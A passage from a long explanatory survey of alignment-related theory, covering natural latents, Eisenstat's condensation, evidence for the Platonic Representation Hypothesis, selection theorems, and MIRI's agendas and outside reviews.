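2. Given Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so those two functions are independent as well.
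3. But both functions always equal Λ′. Given Λ, then, Λ′ is independent of itself.
4. Only a quantity with a single possible value is independent of itself. So once we know Λ, we know Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, which let them keep track of errors, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof. The errors are measures of leftover information in bits. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share up to ε_med bits once we know Λ, and up to ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′ remain after we see either observable, then

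$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \leq \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where *H* is entropy, here the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when we know Λ.

Every mediator determines every redundant variable. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so it is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same observables, each can translate the other's latents into their own.

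Alice can therefore guarantee a translation by using a natural latent, provided that Bob's latent mediates. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that among Alice's mediating latents, only natural ones guarantee a translation. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, which mediates because once we know *X*₁, it can't tell us anything further about *X*₂. He could also use *X*₂, for the same reason. If Alice's latent is to be a function of Bob's whichever he chooses, it must be a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition.

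The guarantee has conditions that real agents may not meet. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about these observables and divide the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂ in the same way. Bob's latent must also explain everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common. The theorem doesn't show how to carry out the translation, which might be hidden deep in Bob's model, and many distributions have no useful natural latent.

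Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why separate minds might converge on natural latents when such latents exist. A system that can pass little information between its parts would benefit from using the smallest mediator, and a system that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs would benefit from tracking what is redundant. These reasons are plausible, but the theorems don't prove that any learning process converges on natural latents.

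### Two batches of 1,000 flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin. Carol's coin may be biased, and she thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the two batches.

The bias is an exact mediator, since the flips are independent once we know it. The median is very nearly redundant, because the two batches almost always have the same median and differ only if the bias is close to 1/2. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who had seen only the second batch would have 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

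A rough check gives about the same number. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The median is seriously uncertain only if the bias lies within 0.03 of 1/2, which Carol gives a probability of 6%. In that range her uncertainty is about one bit, so her average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

With a mediation error of zero, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound is somewhat loose. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is nonzero, and counting them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

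Neither quantity in the example is quite a natural latent. The median doesn't mediate between the two batches. If 900 of the first 1,000 flips are heads, we should expect about 900 heads in the second batch too, and knowing that both batches had mostly heads doesn't account for this. The bias does mediate, but we can't recover it exactly from either batch, because 1,000 flips give almost no information about its third decimal place.

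The error bound also depends on how we divide up the observations. With 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, treating each roll as a separate observable gives a poor bound, because the general bound grows with the number of observables. Treating the rolls as two blocks of 500 gives a much better one.

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell had originally used a weaker form of redundancy, which the bias of a coin can satisfy. A *stochastic* natural latent doesn't have to be recoverable from either observable, as long as each observable provides about as much information about it as both do together. Their translation theorem uses the *deterministic* kind, which does have to be recoverable and which they developed in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024).

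A reader illustrated the difference with a foggy bathroom mirror. Suppose the mirror fogs and your skin gets goose pimples at about the same temperatures. If you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing more about your skin by looking at the mirror. If you know the state of the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at your skin. The temperature is then an approximate stochastic natural latent, although you can't determine it exactly from either the mirror or your skin. Here, an obvious deterministic replacement is whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog.

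In *$500 Bounty Problem* (April 2025), Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a stochastic natural latent can always be replaced by a deterministic one that is nearly as good. This is easy to prove when the conditions hold exactly, but much harder when they hold only approximately. In the exact case, the possible observations fall into separate blocks, like the red and black cards, and the label of the block is a deterministic natural latent. A stochastic one can only add random noise to the label. The result would be useful in practice because stochastic latents are easier to find in data. A researcher could look for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent, and then calculate the deterministic latent.

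*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof in August 2025, after most of four months' work, that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. Going from one to the other was thought to increase the error by a factor of at most nine. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in the proof, and nobody could repair it. The September paper does not depend on the result, because it uses the deterministic definition from the start.

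Lorell proved the conjecture a year later. In *Redux* (August 2026), he describes about a month of work with large language models, which wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem says that for any two observables with finitely many values there is a deterministic latent Γ such that, for every stochastic latent Λ,

$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Gamma) + H(\Gamma \mid X_1) + H(\Gamma \mid X_2) \;\leq\; C\,\big[\, I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1) \,\big]$$

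where *I* is mutual information and *C* is the same constant for every distribution. The brackets contain the total error of the stochastic latent, and the left side is the total error of its replacement.

Lorell's proof gave *C* = 1,771. With that constant, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error of up to 1.77 bits, which is too loose a bound to be useful for a yes-or-no concept. Others soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to about 0.1 bits. A separate calculation showed that no constant below about 1.948 can work, and Lorell's experiments suggest that the best value is close to 2. Another contributor used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for any number of observables.

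The conjecture is true, but the proof hasn't yet given anyone much insight. Lorell declined to write it out in prose, calling it "not suitable for even impolite human company". He hopes a simpler proof with a smaller constant will show why the result holds.

A contributor to the discussion wanted a stronger theorem, in which the replacement mediates at least as well as the original and only its redundancy gets worse, but Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. It uses two bits that usually agree and a stochastic latent that reveals the first bit 1% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. This latent mediates very slightly and has a very small redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't reveal the bit only some of the time, so it either is constant, and mediates slightly less well than the original, or has a hundred times the redundancy error. As the 1% shrinks toward zero, that ratio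 grows without limit. The counterexample doesn't apply to Lorell's theorem, which adds the mediation and redundancy errors together.

### Condensation

A natural latent is one undivided variable, but most of what we know comes in many pieces, some relevant to nearly everything and some to a single question. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) describes how to organize a collection of latent variables. Eisenstat, who co-authored *Factored Space Models* with Garrabrant, and Demski, his main expositor, both came from MIRI's earlier programme and reached much the same question as Wentworth by a different route.

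Demski (2025), in a review also called *Condensation*, explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Each guest asks one or more questions from a known list, all at once. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. Only the amount of text in those notebooks matters, not how much the clerk has to think.

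Suppose one notebook covers fluid mechanics, another covers population dynamics, and both need differential equations. If each notebook explains them separately, the clerk has to carry the same material twice for a guest who asks about both subjects. It is better to put the explanation in a third notebook with both tags. Ordinary data compression gives no reason to keep subjects apart, because it minimizes the total length of the file, and the user usually has to unpack the whole file to find one fact. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski calls the notebooks' advantage "local relevance", meaning that typical questions need only a small part of the store.

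For example, three friends each order a drink. Depending on the weather, they all choose hot drinks or all choose cold ones, and the two are equally likely. Each friend then tosses a coin to choose between tea and coffee if the drinks are hot, or between juice and water if they are cold. Each order contains two bits of information, but one of them, hot or cold, is common to all three. The table shows how many bits the clerk must fetch when a guest asks what some of the friends ordered.

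| Way of filing the answers | One friend | Two friends | Three friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A complete notebook for each friend | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One notebook for hot or cold, plus one for each friend's coin toss | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Information in the answers | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the third scheme, which gives "hot or cold" its own notebook, reaches the minimum for every guest.

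In the formal theory, the answers are given variables *X*, and the notebooks are latent variables Λ_A, where *A* is the set of questions on the tag. For every question, the notebooks with its tag must together determine the answer. Eisenstat's conditioned score for a set of questions *S* is

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{A \,\cap\, S \,\neq\, \varnothing} H\big(\Lambda_A \mid \text{all } \Lambda_B \text{ with } B \supsetneq A\big) \;\geq\; H(X_S)$$

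The sum covers every notebook the clerk fetches. Each notebook counts only for the information it adds to the notebooks that have all its tags and more, because the clerk fetches those anyway. For example, a friend's notebook containing the word "tea" holds two bits, but counts as only one once the clerk knows that the drinks were hot. The score can't be lower than the information in the answers. If the score equals that information for every *S*, the arrangement is a perfect condensation.

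Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same answers agree. For any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with at least those questions contain the same information in both condensations, so each collection determines the other. Two clerks might use different words, or one might add the hot-or-cold bit to every notebook, but both would have to give that bit the same place. The theorem extends to imperfect condensations. Some information may then end up in notebooks with slightly different tags, so the comparison has to allow for a somewhat larger collection on one side.

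Researchers proved in 2026 that natural latents fit inside this theory. Given a natural latent, we can build a condensation by putting the latent in a notebook with every tag, putting each observation in its own notebook, and leaving all other notebooks empty. The condensation's error is at most about twice the latent's. The theorem that two natural latents determine each other then becomes a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. Conversely, all the notebooks in a good condensation that bear on more than one of a chosen set of questions together form a weaker kind of natural latent. We may need all but one of the answers to recover it, whereas a single answer is enough for the usual kind.

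Condensation is therefore more general, but it has trouble with some simple data. Suppose the three answers are two fair coin tosses and whether they match. Each answer contains one bit, and any two are independent but together determine the third. No set of notebooks reaches the minimum for every guest. Demski traces such failures to interaction information, which measures what three or more variables share and can be negative.

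His other reservations are that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that the rule for fetching notebooks, on which the theorems depend, looks artificial. A clerk who could choose notebooks in any way would retrieve the least information by storing a separate compressed answer for every possible request. To rule this out, the theory would need to count the information stored as well as the information retrieved. Demski suggests that a trade-off between the two might give an interesting theory of abstraction, somewhat like condensation.

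Eisenstat's proposed further work is mostly about finding conditions loose enough for realistic data. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a visual scene in which one variable gives the rough shape of a tree and others give the details of its branches. If the tree is much larger than the branches, the theory cleanly separates the shape from the details. If the scales overlap, someone may need to see a branch to know the shape of the tree, and it is unclear which notebook the information belongs in.

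Eisenstat's simplest hard case is a random walk, which moves one step up or down at each moment. One person might summarize it by its position at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on. Another might divide the walk at different points. Both summaries are reasonable, but their variables don't match one to one. However, a few variables in one summary nearly determine any variable in the other. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best agreement we can get. If so, different minds could understand each other without having the same list of concepts.

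Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what minds have in common without assuming this. But Demski notes that the existing mathematics doesn't reflect the difference, because when a perfect condensation exists, there is only one correct set of latent variables, apart from how they are written down.

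### What the theory still lacks

By the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell had shifted their main effort away from natural latents. Wentworth wrote that natural latents were arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone had on the problem, and that he was looking for the next one. He divided the search into two parts, studying physical systems and studying minds.

On the physical side, natural latents can identify some structure within a summary. For instance, they can separate the summary of an electronic circuit into particular wires and transistors, by checking which parts of the summary are natural for which pieces of the circuit. But Wentworth listed three things that they mostly leave open:

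- *Representation.* The theory says which information to keep but not what form to keep it in. Wentworth is struck by how often people draw boxes joined by lines, in circuit diagrams and many other places, and would like to know whether every high-level description can take this form.
- *High-level laws.* Natural latents may pick out the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas without giving the law that connects them. There is no general account of what such laws look like or how to derive them efficiently from the details.
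- *Getting back to the details.* Given the temperature of a gas, we might want to generate a realistic arrangement of molecules in one small region. To do that we would first need a realistic arrangement around its edge, and Wentworth doesn't know how to produce one.

A commenter suggested instead that people use diagrams of boxes and lines because they can't follow very many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because it would have too many arrows to follow. If this is right, a much more capable mind might use something else.

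Wentworth considers the study of minds less advanced. Researchers would train several kinds of neural network on real-world data and look for general laws for how patterns in the data end up inside the networks. Ideally, they could discover these laws without already knowing the patterns. They could then look inside a trained network to learn which abstractions the world contains.

He expects this to need something like singular learning theory, which relates what a statistical model learns to the geometry of its possible solutions. Another commenter objected that the basic version of this theory describes a learner that compares every possible setting of the network, whereas real training moves from each setting to a nearby one. By the commenter's rough estimate, if a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, the time to find it grows like *e*^(1000*c*), where *c*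 depends on the training method. If training can build the solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the time grows like *e*^(50*c*). A network may therefore never find the best summary of its data if no series of small improvements leads there. Two networks trained on data from the same world may also represent that world differently because their improvements came in a different order.

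## Evidence on whether different minds form the same concepts

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems give conditions under which two minds can translate each other's concepts, but they don't show that real learners meet those conditions. Researchers can look for evidence in neural networks, because many have now been trained separately and anyone can inspect the released ones. Research on tiling agents and reflective oracles never had comparable systems to test. Machine-learning researchers outside agent foundations ran most of the tests, and they were asking a slightly different question.

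### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and inputs the network treats as similar get similar embeddings. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things; in the hypothesis, images and captions are shadows of the same world.

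To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues checked which inputs each one places close together, because embeddings from different networks can't be compared number by number. They used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they listed its nearest neighbours in a vision network and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted the image–caption pairs on both lists. With ten neighbours on each list, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 out of 1.

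Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, so the two lists shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement. They also compared 78 vision networks and found that those able to do more tasks were more alike.

They suggested three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also proved a result about an idealized world made of separate events. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. For such a network, the ideal similarity between two events *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

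$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur close together. If each event has exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions. Both networks then learn the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised the scores. They also acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

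### How much of the agreement is real

Part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that on many measures even unrelated embeddings look somewhat similar, and more so when they have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data many times so that images no longer matched their captions, and repeated the whole calculation each time. They counted only the part of the real score that was higher than shuffled data would usually reach.

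They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure of the embeddings' overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. So more capable language models matched vision models more closely on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs were.

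A network's design can also produce high scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a similar measure of overall arrangement and found that untrained models scored 0.864 with one another, while trained ones scored 0.612. A high score is weak evidence of shared learning unless we know what untrained networks would score.

Vision and language models may also agree only coarsely about which items are neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a much larger collection, a vision network may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, and the image–text score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language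 models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The image–text score stayed stable as the collection grew when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

Missing detail in the captions explains only some of this gap. In a further test with captions of up to 500 words, agreement between vision and language models stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision networks. Language models agreed closely with one another about the fine detail, so they had captured it from the captions but organized it differently from the vision networks.

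Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones no longer became more similar to vision networks as they improved on reasoning benchmarks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to a vision network was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematics problems was not significantly correlated with similarity.

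With the better captions, some image–text scores rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But these tests again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they measured coarse agreement and don't contradict the finding about fine detail.

### Translating between models

If two models really organize the world in the same way, it should be possible to translate between them without a dictionary. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn passages of text into embeddings. They took a million passages for one model and a different million for the other, so the translator never saw the same passage in both forms. They trained it to meet three requirements:

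- A separate network can't distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
- Translating an embedding into the other model's form and back returns the original.
- Passages that were close together stay close together.

The test of the translator was how often it placed a passage's embedding closer to the other model's own embedding of that passage than to any other candidate. The ranges in the table cover different pairs of models.

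| Material | Candidates | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, like the training text | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–100% |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, to or from CLIP (a model trained on images with captions) | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Some of these models were built on the same base network, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without a translator. For models with different bases, matching the raw embeddings worked no better than chance, so the translator must have found structure the models shared. But the translator was much less reliable on unfamiliar material, and Jha and colleagues had to train it several times and keep the best version.

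Models can share an arrangement of concepts without using it in the same way. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested for shared use by altering a model's internal processing. For each word, they calculated the change inside a model that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words, not including "dog" or "elephant", to fit a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, from a language model trained only on text to a model that also processes images. They subtracted the text model's change for "dog" from its change for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to the second model's processing of a photograph of a dog. The second model then answered that the picture showed an elephant.

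The second model had learned from images paired with text, which might explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers that had never been trained on text. A rotation fitted on nearly 600 class names also worked for classes left out of the fitting, and it worked in both directions. This is better evidence of shared concepts than a similarity score, because changing the representation changed what the model did. But the classifiers had been trained to sort pictures into 1,000 categories chosen by people, so the test doesn't show that a network would find those categories by itself.

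Training can make agreement more or less likely. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, studied networks that learn to give similar embeddings to two views of the same thing, while keeping embeddings in general spread out. They proved that an image network and a text network learn the same embedding, up to a rotation, under three main conditions:

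- Each image or text determines the state of the world it depicts.
- The pairs used for training connect the same states of the world in both cases.
- The best solution is unique apart from rotation.

The choice of pairs matters because two parts of one description share wording as well as a scene, while two people's descriptions share only the scene. A network trained on parts of the same description may therefore use some of its capacity to represent wording, which has no counterpart in an image. Balestriero and LeCun argue that predicting the next word has this drawback. Their text network with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of descriptions by different people, scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia test, while a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154.

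This resembles the redundancy condition for natural latents, since the network keeps what it can learn from either description. It also makes agreement depend on what the designers count as two views of the same thing, much as Alice and Bob's translation depends on their dividing the world the same way.

### What similarity shows about concepts

A similarity score shows that two networks group a particular set of inputs in related ways, but it doesn't identify a concept in either network. Two networks might both put pictures of cows close together, one because of the animals and the other because of the grass. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a mental state occurs in response to horses and also to cows on dark nights, the correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents "horse" or "horse or cow on a dark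 night".

These scores also do not test for mediation and redundancy, the two conditions for a natural latent. Still, the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues found is roughly what we would expect from the theory. A photograph and a short caption both show that there is a car, but often only the photograph shows its pose. The results with long captions are less favourable to the theory, because the models organized detail differently even when it was available to both.

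The models' broad categories may also resemble ours. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, dispute the larger claim that artificial networks and brains converge on universal representations. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it.

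*An Ontology of Representations*, a post from February 2026, accepts that networks converge but attributes this to their learning from the same human-scale data. People decided what to photograph, designed the satellites and medical scanners, and chose which results to keep. Adding more datasets widens the coverage but doesn't remove those choices. The post also argues that the best-known examples of convergence are unrepresentative. Many vision networks develop edge detectors, but these are close to the mathematically best way to encode an image. Their presence in many networks is therefore little evidence about whether networks will agree on dogs or trees.

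The post disputes the claim that the important features of reality generally take the form of natural latents, not the mathematics behind them. Temperature is the average energy of the molecules in an ideal gas but something quite different in radiation. Newton's mass and Einstein's mass agree numerically in many cases but behave differently in others. Physics may therefore be a patchwork of descriptions that each work at their own scale, and a learner with more data might end up with a similar patchwork.

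One reader replied with results from networks trained on which items tend to occur close together in a sequence. Shuffling the order removed 95% of the signal, and the method worked for gene expression as well as text, so shared training data couldn't fully explain the results. But the reader also found that the networks didn't always converge. A network that could memorize its data reached 97% accuracy without learning anything that transferred to new material, while the same design, given too much data to memorize, reached only 43% but learned concepts that did transfer.

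The networks in all these tests learned from data that people had collected, so the tests can't separate the world's influence from the influence of human choices about what to record.

### What a capable agent must contain

Another approach is to prove that any successful agent must have certain internal features. Wentworth calls such results selection theorems, because they show what a system must be like inside if evolution, training or competition selected it for its behavior. The argument that agents with circular preferences will lose money to traders is an early example.

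In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which holds that a successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. But their definition allows trivial models, as Nayebi points out in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026), an article on Carnegie Mellon University's machine-learning blog. On a simple task, an agent can succeed by always doing the same thing, without predicting anything.

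Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their agent sees the complete state of its environment and doesn't choose at random. It must also be good at every goal *g* in a sufficiently rich family of tasks that take several steps:

$$P(\text{agent achieves } g) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } g)$$

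Here π ranges over all possible policies, and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best policy. Any agent that meets these conditions must contain a world model, meaning a good estimate of the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

An agent's choices can reveal such an estimate. Suppose, for example, that pressing a lever turns on a lamp 70% of the time.

1. We ask the agent to press the lever 100 times, after first betting on whether the lamp will come on at most *r* times or more than *r* times.
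2. If *r* is 69, "more than 69" is the better bet, with a 55% chance of winning against 45%.
3. If *r* is 70, "at most 70" is better, with a 54% chance against 46%.
4. An agent that must reach at least 90% of the best possible chance can't afford the worse bet in either case, so its choice changes at exactly 70. Anyone who watches it make these bets can infer that the lamp's probability is about 0.7.

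The agent therefore has the information, though not necessarily in a form we would recognize as a model. The requirement is also very demanding, because the agent has to do well on every goal and see its whole environment. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which he summarizes in the article, relaxes both conditions. Its agents may act at random, do badly on some goals and see only part of their environment, as long as their average shortfall on certain test tasks is small.

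Suppose two situations look the same now and are equally likely, but the agent's earlier observations distinguish them. An event has a 90% chance of happening in one and a 10% chance in the other. An agent that remembers those observations can win 90% of its bets on the event, while one that has forgotten them wins only half. If an agent wins at least 86% of its bets on average, it can have forgotten them in at most a tenth of cases. An agent that performs well must therefore remember whatever changes the best decision.

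Nayebi shows that the agent must retain information about the observable results of its actions. It need not know the true rules of its environment, because different hidden rules can produce the same observations. When the agent has a mixture of tasks, it must also keep track of hidden conditions that affect several of them. For example, an animal that has seen a predator should change both where it looks for food and how it goes home, even after the predator is out of sight.

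Nayebi also proves that if two agents solve the same tasks with the least possible internal machinery, there is an exact mapping between their internal states. The mapping may be extremely complicated, but he argues that for modern deep networks it is at most linear.

These theorems support convergence only among agents that face the same tasks. An agent doesn't need to distinguish situations when the difference never affects its success. A thermostat, for example, can control temperature by comparing the current reading with a set point, without predicting anything. Wentworth hopes for the stronger result that agents with very different goals would share concepts. The world model of Richens and colleagues is also not an abstraction, since it covers every transition between states. An embedded agent couldn't store that much about its world.

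### Objections to the natural abstraction programme

In 2023 Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan reviewed Wentworth's programme in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. They found gaps in the proofs, the connection to alignment and the method. The main theorems described infinite limits, such as endlessly long chains of variables, and didn't show that learning systems would find the abstractions. Lang, Jenner and Chan also wanted more precise definitions and more experiments.

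The work on natural latents addressed much of the criticism of the proofs by giving explicit definitions and error bounds for as few as two observables, but it did not address the point about learning. The record on method is mixed, since the 2025 proof about stochastic latents failed but a computer has checked its 2026 replacement. The gap in relevance largely remains, because a guarantee that two concepts can be translated doesn't help anyone find either of them inside a network.

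A commenter on the 2025 update to *The Plan* doubted that there was one theory to find. The commenter compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, and thought that each probably depends on many separate ideas.

Another commenter objected to the step in Wentworth's plan that makes one of an AI's own concepts its goal. The commenter argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different architecture might not find them natural. How people's values change as they learn and reflect may also depend on human minds, so even an AI that understood our present values might extend them to new situations in ways we would reject.

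One possible reply is that people are part of the world, so an AI that has to predict them has a reason to learn what they mean by love, even if it has no use for the concept itself. But it has less reason to learn what people would value after long reflection, since there is no data on this.

Another participant in the discussion argued that a human-like architecture would make an AI more likely to have our concepts but wouldn't make it easier to point to them, and that a good outcome requires being able to point to them. Critics of the plan also doubted that a mind has a single place where its goal could be replaced. They imagined trying to edit a person to spend 50 years on one mathematical problem. The person would eventually ask why they were doing this, and removing the ability to ask might also destroy the ability to do mathematics. A defender replied that people can plan quite well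 for goals they don't hold, which suggests that planning ability is at least partly separate from goals. The critic accepted this for short periods but not for a lifetime.

Wentworth himself has warned against applying the theory directly to large language models. He thinks anyone who tries is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and agency. His own proposed study of trained networks would ideally use data from physical systems, such as images or video. Most of the tests described here use language models, so by his standard they are indirect evidence at best, even when the results are encouraging.

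## How staff, money and deep learning changed the work

None of the language models in those tests existed in 2013, when MIRI began full-time technical research. As deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) advanced over the next decade, MIRI's leaders concluded that they had less time than they had thought. Donations also let them hire more people and try other methods. These changes explain much of what MIRI did after 2015, but less of the field's turn to abstraction.

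### A second agenda for machine learning

The 2014 agenda largely left open when and how people would build advanced AI. In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who made up half of MIRI's research team, would spend most of their time on it.

MIRI's *New paper*, which launched the finished agenda that July, lists eight problems about systems that learn in much the same way as the systems of the time. One problem is how a system should handle unusual cases. For example, a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty might have to decide whether the cat counts as food. It could stop and ask, or assume that anything doubtful isn't food, but nobody knew how to state the second rule mathematically.

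According to a comment under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, the agenda was meant for a pessimistic scenario in which advanced AI arrives soon and is about as poorly understood as deep learning.

By 2017 Taylor, who led the project, had stopped working on it. She explained that the team had chosen problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, whereas with logical uncertainty researchers had felt strongly that a solution must exist. It was also unclear what would count as solving the new problems, and she had spent much of her time on other work, including logical induction. She thus identified the difficulty of the problems as a cause. Staff departures are a plausible second cause. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) mentions unusually high turnover among researchers that year but doesn't link it to the agenda.

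### What outside reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had recently taken up AI safety, assessed MIRI's theoretical work in 2016. MIRI submitted five recent results, four on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about themselves. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and two other technical advisers divided the four written papers among themselves for review. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

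Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced AI powerful enough to transform society within 20 years. The foundation recommended a grant of $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

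The five results were a poor sample of MIRI's best work. The foundation had asked for papers by newer staff, and it wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have collaborated on. That excluded the papers on FairBot and reflective oracles. Logical induction had not been written up and was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Comparing the results with a student's output may also undervalue the work of stating a new problem, which can be harder than solving it.

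Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the agenda and set out his doubts in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory accounts of how an AI should reason, and that people should worry about any advanced AI they couldn't describe well enough to trust. But he had found no case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to design or repair a real AI system, and he thought early advanced systems would probably not fit such descriptions.

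He also noted that few AI researchers supported this work, though some had taken up other MIRI topics, such as getting AI to accept correction. He thought MIRI's isolation from universities explained why philosophers neglected its decision theory, which he rated highly. He was less convinced that it explained AI researchers' lack of interest, because the reviewers of the 2016 papers had mostly understood what they were criticizing.

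Dewey gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build safe systems, assuming it matured and people did little other work on AI safety. He halved this to allow for other approaches, above all training AI to reason from human examples and feedback. Developers have since made that kind of training standard, so he was right about which approach they would use, but that doesn't show it will keep much more capable systems safe.

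In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, even though its advisers were still sceptical on balance. It did so largely because a machine-learning researcher it considered outstanding had written a very positive review of logical induction. In 2019 it added about $2.65 million over two years. The earlier critical review held back MIRI's growth for about a year, but there is no documented sign that it changed what MIRI studied. MIRI had announced the machine-learning agenda before the foundation published its verdict.

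### Software, secrecy and deconfusion

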